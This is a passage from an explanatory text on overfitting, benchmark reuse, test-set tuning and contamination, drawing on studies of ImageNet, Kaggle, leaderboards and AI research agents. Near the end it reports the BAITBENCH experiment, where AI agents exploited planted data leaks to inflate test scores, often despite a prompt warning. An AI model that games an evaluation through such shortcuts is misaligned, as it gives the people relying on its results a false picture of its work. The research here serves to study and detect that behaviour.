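Their proof needs infinitely many possible examples, since otherwise a test could try them all. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) removed this condition by limiting the total number of examples the test can feed to the learner. Suppose labels are yes or no and each papaya has 20 yes-or-no attributes, which makes about a million inputs. A test that trains 100 times on 1,000 papayas can try at most 100,000 of these inputs, which raises the limit on its power by only about a tenth. When data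 are scarce, exhaustive search is essentially the only method that works for every learner.

One can impose stability, instead of testing for it, by *bagging*, which trains the learner on many random subsamples and averages the outputs. Soloff and colleagues proved that bagging limits the effect of deleting one example, whatever the learner. In *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, Barber and Samworth (2026) extend this guarantee to other ways of averaging and other changes to the data, such as corrupted entries.

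However, this guarantee is too weak for a test of the learner's risk. For outputs between 0 and 1 and subsamples of 500 out of 1,000 papayas, deleting one papaya changes the averaged output by at most 1.6 points (in root mean square). Luo and Barber's formula for this kind of average multiplies that figure by √n, so the bound on the typical distance between a model's risk and the learner's is 50 points. Subsamples of ten papayas would lower the bound to 5 points, but a learner that averages models trained on only ten papayas each may predict poorly.

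### When the learner's risk is unnecessary or easy to estimate

Many users never need to know the learner's risk. A buyer who will use one model for the whole season cares about that model, and she can certify it with a fresh holdout. If she drew the bad sample, the holdout error would be about 50%, and she could discard the model. Luo and Barber do not say which of the two questions matters more. The learner's risk matters to a researcher who proposes a new method and implies that it will also work well on other people's data.

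That researcher can get an answer by choosing a training size far below the available data. With 30,000 papayas, she can train on 29 separate sets of 1,000 and score on the remaining 1,000. But the result describes the learner trained on 1,000 examples, while in practice people would train it on all 30,000, where it would presumably predict better.

The limits also apply only to tests that treat the learner as a black box. Luo and Barber note that the average risk of a nearest-neighbour rule is relatively easy to estimate even when the distribution is unknown. If the rule uses softness alone and no two readings are equal, each stored papaya is the nearest neighbour of at most two others, one on each side. Replacing a papaya can therefore change at most five of the losses in the leave-one-out estimate: its own, those of two old neighbours and those of two new ones. With 10,000 papayas, McDiarmid's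 inequality puts the estimate within 6.8 percentage points of its average with 95% confidence. That average is the learner's risk at 9,999 examples, so a single sample is enough to estimate it. The calculation requires knowing how the rule works, which rules out a hidden trigger.

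## 2019 to 2026: how repeatedly used benchmarks held up

Most published comparisons of learners use *benchmarks*, public data sets with a shared, fixed test set. In theory, years of adaptive reuse should have made the popular ones unreliable. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and ImageNet has 50,000 images that most papers treat as a test set. By 2021 tens of thousands of papers had used ImageNet (Arora and Zhang, 2021, *Rip van Winkle's Razor*). Research teams try many models, publish the best, and copy settings and code from one another, so information about the test set passes from paper to paper. With exact scores, choosing k models this way can push the error in estimating true risk to order √(k/n), which could make the test set useless once k reaches n.

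### Rebuilding the test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this damage by building new test sets with the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the original ones, and two of the team did the labeling that students had done before. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs of about the same age from the same website, Flickr, asked crowd workers to pick those that showed the right object, and kept 10,000. They then scored a decade's worth of published models on both the old and new test sets.

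Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop equalled about five years of progress. Chance cannot explain drops this large, because the 95% margin of error for accuracy on 10,000 images is at most about one point. Either the models had adapted to the old test images, or the new images came from a harder distribution.

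Models ranked almost the same on the new test sets as on the old ones, and each point gained on the old set went with a gain of 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. If adaptation had hurt the models, it should have hurt recent ones most, since they came after the most tuning. Their scores would have levelled off on the new sets while still rising on the old ones.

Harder images can produce this pattern. Suppose that difficulty varies among images along a bell curve, that each model has a certain skill, and that a model classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

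accuracy = Φ( (skill − average difficulty) / √(1 + variance of difficulty) )

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every model. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but it fits their results closely. The last column of the table lowers that number by 0.45 for every CIFAR-10 model and by 0.34 for every ImageNet model.

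| Model | Accuracy on old set | Accuracy on new set | Prediction from one fixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors (no deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.5% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
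| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% |

AlexNet lost 12.5 points on the new test set, while the best model lost 10.7. Arora and Zhang argue that AlexNet's designers may have developed it on the 2010 edition of ImageNet, without using the 2012 images at all. If adaptation to the old test set caused these losses, a model that never adapted to it should have lost little.

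Accuracy depended heavily on which images were chosen. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of the workers picked each photograph as an example of its class. This share averaged 0.73 in the main new ImageNet set, close to the 0.71 of the old set. A second set from the same pool averaged 0.85, and accuracy on it was only 3.2 points lower than on the old set. A third averaged 0.93, and accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher. The gap between the hardest and easiest new sets, about 14 points, was as large as the accuracy range of all the convolutional networks they tested that beat AlexNet. Choosing images differently can easily shift a distribution, but differences in average share don't fully explain the original drop, because the main set was much harder than the old one at nearly the same average share.

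These results rule out score inflation that grows with tuning, but not inflation that all models share equally, since that would change neither the ranking nor the slope. Detecting shared inflation would require new images from exactly the original distribution.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests supply such data. The host splits the test set at random into a public and a private part, and scores every submission on the public part during the contest. The host reveals the private scores, which decide the winner, only at the end. In 2019 Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores across 120 contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

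They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores nearly matched across the whole range of submissions, and the organizers of the exception confirmed that its split was not properly random. Two more contests had large gaps among their top 10% of submissions. One had a test set of about 4,000 recordings from only seven people, and the other had a public test set of 90 examples. In the remaining contests, the gaps were typically below one percentage point.

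One speech recognition contest received 24,263 submissions, scored on a public test set of 3,171 examples. If the labels had been yes or no, a majority-vote attack using that many exact scores would have reached about 99% accuracy on the public set without learning anything about the task. But among the contest's top submissions, accuracy was slightly higher on the private test set than on the public one.

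Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often chance alone would produce gaps as large as those they saw. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts in most of the biggest contests, and most common among the top submissions, so some adaptation probably took place. But with a test set of 200,000 examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Entrants also knew that the private score would decide the contest, so they had reason to distrust small public gains, whereas researchers who report results on a public benchmark have no private score to check them.

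### Why reuse did so little harm

The √(k/n) law is a worst case, and Blum and Hardt had suggested that ordinary researchers avoid it by in effect running the Ladder. Bertran, Roth and Wu review other explanations in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). Mania and colleagues proved in 2019 that reuse does less harm when the candidate models mostly make the same predictions. Two models' scores can differ only because of examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If two equally good models differ in this way on 10% of 10,000 images, luck typically separates their scores by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 if they differ on 1%. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019 that attacks gain less when there are many classes. Zrnic and Hardt studied analysts who mostly respond to recent results, an idea that Arora and Zhang call interesting but think nobody can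 test.

Arora and Zhang's explanation applies the bound for short descriptions to the test set. If the description language was fixed before anyone drew the n test examples, reuse can inflate the score of a model with an L-bit description only by an amount of order √(L/n), however many models researchers tried. Writing out a network's parameters or code would take far too many bits, but Arora and Zhang observe that a description of the training method is enough. A paper must describe that method well enough for a referee to repeat it, and the referee, starting from different random parameters, gets a different network that performs about as well.

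The length of the recipe depends on what the referee already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine one who knows everything that was known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since, like Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years. "Train with momentum 0.9" is clear to this referee, because momentum is older than ImageNet. "Use batch normalization" is not. That technique came later and may have caught on because it helped on the test set, so the recipe has to spell it out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is then at most the number p that solves

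p = test error + √( 2·ln 2·p(1 − p)·(L + log₂(C/δ)) / n )

where C is the longest description allowed, here 5,000 bits. The factor p(1 − p) narrows the margin when errors are rare.

Arora and Zhang wrote a 426-bit recipe for the image network ResNet-152. The network's measured error was 4.49% (counting an error only when the right class is not among its five best guesses), and the bound limits its true risk to 7.39%. The 426-bit length assumes that the referee knows AlexNet's training procedure. If the referee doesn't, the recipe takes 729 bits and the limit rises to 8.49%. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, five-guess accuracy fell by 8.2 points on average. If ResNet-152 is typical, reuse can account for at most about 2.9 of those points.

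The counting involves judgment, for instance about how many bits a word of English takes. Also, strictly speaking, the bound applies to the network the referee would train, not the published one.

### A test with AI research agents

An AI agent can start with nothing but its prompt, whereas researchers cannot forget what they have learned from a validation set. Bertran and colleagues used this difference to test the explanation on eight data sets, including census records, images and text. All their agents were instances of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus. One agent, the explorer, trained models and saw their validation scores for up to several hundred rounds. A second agent summarized the explorer's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third, the reproducer, built its own model using only this summary and the training data, with no access to the validation set.

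The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on fresh data throughout. Bertran and colleagues had the reproducer try to recreate each of the 41 models that had set a new best score. Given a 32-token summary, it came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, in 38 cases. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With an empty summary, reproducers only matched the explorers' first attempts, so they needed the summaries to match the later gains. A 16-token summary was enough to reproduce the performance of one language model recipe with about 30 unusual settings, but an 8-token summary was not.

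In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat its best so far. On all eight data sets, the resulting models did as well on fresh data as those built with full scores, or slightly better.

Such sparse feedback also yields a guarantee for the explorer's own models. When the explorer sets its j-th record, it knows nothing about the validation set except when the records so far occurred. The first submission always sets a record, so with at most T submissions there are at most C(T − 1, j − 1) possible histories, where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b items out of a. Each history leads to one model, which otherwise does not depend on the validation data. Combining Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over the histories, and over up to K records, gives

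margin at record j = √( ln( 2K·C(T − 1, j − 1) / δ ) / (2n) )

With 50 submissions, up to 7 records and 5,000 validation examples, the 95% margin is 2.4 points at the first record and 4.7 at the seventh, when there are about 14 million possible histories. The margin for a single model fixed in advance would be 1.9 points. Bertran and colleagues also derive a version for error rates that is tighter when errors are rare. On CIFAR-10, where the final validation accuracy was about 94%, it places the true accuracy between 2.50 points below and 1.99 points above that.

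The summaries give a much weaker guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token texts that the margin for 5,000 examples is about 20 points. The reproduction results are therefore evidence that the strategies are simple, but by themselves they guarantee little about true risk.

If a gain depends on the particular validation examples, a short summary should not be enough to reproduce it. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy by any means. They also made overfitting easier on some tasks, for example by cutting CIFAR-10's validation set to 200 images and making 10% of the labels wrong. The explorers trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. The researchers flagged a checkpoint when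 the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than what a reproducer achieved from a 128-token summary. This rule caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints (100% sensitivity) and cleared 58 of the other 64 (91% specificity).

Training on the validation set is a crude way to overfit, and the experiment does not show whether the rule would catch subtler forms. The reproducer also differs from Arora and Zhang's referee, because its training data probably include years of papers about models tuned on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and perhaps some of the test labels. It may therefore start with information about the test set that the summary does not need to include. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that memorized validation data would undermine their argument, and suggest repeating the test on data collected after the model's training ended. One of their eight data sets, a table of gene-expression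 data generated by a program, already avoids most of this problem, and the 32-token summaries worked at all four of its checkpoints.

### Several ways to be the best

Nearly all these studies rank models by a single score, while benchmarks for language models often report five or ten. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that reporting several scores weakens the Ladder's protection, which relies on the fact that the best value of a single score can rise by a clear margin only a few times.

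Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and three models are submitted in turn. Their error rates on the first and second tasks are 10% and 90%, then 40% and 40%, then 90% and 10%. With the tasks weighted equally, the models' average errors are 50%, 40% and 50%, so the third model is not a new best. But for a user who cares only about the second task, it is the best by 30 points, so a leaderboard that covers every possible weighting has to report it. The number of successive models that can each be a new best under some weighting can grow exponentially with the number of tasks.

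An analyst can use these records to learn about the test data. She prepares a series of models in advance, each certain to be the best under some weighting, and adds to each a small loss that depends on the answer to a question about the test data. Each model is still the best under its weighting whatever the answer is, so the published best score reveals the answer. With k submissions, she can get answers to k adaptively chosen questions.

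For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the test set needs to grow only like log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k, the test set must grow like √k, even if the leaderboard shows only the winner. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. If users can rank models on single criteria but not on mixtures of them, the √k requirement applies only once the number of criteria is of order k.

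Allouah and Duchi tested the weakness on archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They split each benchmark's questions into a reused part and a held-out part, after setting some aside for choosing models, and proceeded as follows:

1. Choose two real language models that tend to fail on different questions.
2. Create thousands of *routers*. Each one assigns every question to one of the two models at random.
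3. Submit the routers and keep those whose published results look good.
4. Build a final router that sends each question to the model most of the kept routers chose.

They compared two kinds of feedback. In the first, the leaderboard published a score only when a router set a new record for the average over tasks. In the second, it published a router's scores on every task unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

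| Benchmark | Routers submitted | False winners, records only | False winners, scores by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | | 48.5% | 95.2% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any of the 250 trials per benchmark. Requiring a minimum improvement helped much more with a single score than with scores by task. When the leaderboard ignored improvements of half a point or less on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% for records and 66.8% for scores by task.

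Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Developers do not train language models by submitting 32,768 random routers, and similarity between real models may also protect benchmarks with many criteria. The reassuring results from ImageNet do not show whether it does, because they come from development that mostly followed a single score.

### Tuning on the test set

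Some widely used code chooses a learner's settings by their test scores, which textbooks forbid. PyTorch's official ImageNet example evaluates the model after every pass over the training data and keeps the version that scores best on the same images used to report results. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured the effect of this practice in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026). They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. For each of eight network designs per benchmark, they drew new training, validation and test samples 30 times and tried 30 random settings each time. They then compared the test scores of the model that did best on the test sample and the model that did best on the validation sample.

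| Benchmark | Inflation from choosing on the test set, in points | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Change in ranking if all designs do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (artificial digits) | 0.7 to 1.6 | 1.8 to 2.5 | none |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | none |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 2.7 | none |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.4 | one neighbouring pair swaps |
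| CoLA (grammar) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | one neighbouring pair swaps |

Inflation appeared in all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, but in 35 of them it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The top design never changed. The inflated gains were not real improvements, since the two ways of choosing did equally well, apart from noise, when the team rescored the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on the images that Recht and colleagues had collected. When only one design was tuned on the test set, it overtook at least one better design in 18 of the 40 cases.

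The theory predicts the small effects seen in this experiment. Each run drew its 30 settings at random, without regard to earlier scores, so no adaptive reuse took place within a run. With 10,000 test examples, the margin that covers 30 models fixed in advance is 1.9 points, compared with 1.4 for a single model. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier results, including tuning by hand, could inflate scores more.

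### Contamination

Reusing a test set lets information about it reach a model through scores. *Contamination* occurs when test examples or near copies of them get into the training data.

When a fifth of the holdout papayas were also in the training sample, the lookup table's holdout error was about 40%, although its true risk was 50%. Near copies can have the same effect. If the buyer measured those papayas twice and left the second readings in the training sample, the readings would differ in the last digit, and a search for exact duplicates would find nothing. A table that gives the stored label for any reading extremely close to a stored one would still label them correctly. With a holdout of 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality would put the table's true risk between 35.7% and 44.3%, and a larger holdout with the same share of copies would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

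Contamination can also reverse a ranking. A simple rule with a true risk of 45% would have an error of about 45% on this holdout and rank below the table. Tuning on the test set did little harm to rankings when all competitors did it, because it raised their scores by similar amounts. Contamination, however, helps only models whose training data contain the copies, and it helps them more the more they store.

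Language models are especially likely to have seen test questions in training, because they train on text from the web, where many benchmarks also appear. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 42.6% took questions from existing benchmarks and 38.2% from human exams and other existing sources. They warn that reused material is more likely to be in a model's training data. Filters that remove only exact matches miss paraphrases.

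Training on text that contains no test questions can still help a model answer them. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, and mixed them into the training text of existing language models at a rate of 5%. The models became better at answering questions about the events, though some results suggest that they may have picked up the general character of the fiction rather than particular facts. The test score is still a fair estimate of the true risk if the training text would help equally with new questions of the same kind, but it is too high if the text covers the test questions better than new ones.

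A controlled experiment from August 2026 shows how much a leak can improve a test score. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents tables of data and asked them to predict a number as accurately as possible on a public test set. In one task, each test row had near duplicates in the training data with exactly the same target. The target was the sum of a part that depends on the 50 features and a random offset that a row shares only with its duplicates. A model that doesn't exploit the duplicates can learn the first part but not the offset. A model that copies the target of the nearest training row gets both, as the buyer's table does.

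Two language models judged whether each submission relied on the leak, and on this task their verdict was yes 72.5% of the time. A second task leaked targets through repeated identifiers, such as ones that might mark the same user or device. Over these two tasks, the typical prediction error (the square root of the average squared error) rose from the public test set to a held-out set without leaks by a median of 1.005 for submissions judged to use the shortcut and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the held-out scores, so this gap does not independently confirm their verdicts. Across these two tasks and a third, a warning in the prompt against leaks lowered the rate of shortcuts only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The researchers planted these leaks, so the results don't show how common leaks are in published benchmarks.

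Writing the test questions after a model's training has ended rules out contamination, but it requires collecting new data. The rebuilt ImageNet set shows how far the distribution can shift even when researchers carefully copy the original procedure. A new test set can still rank models if none of them trained on it, but a lower score on it could mean that the old score was inflated or that the new questions are harder.
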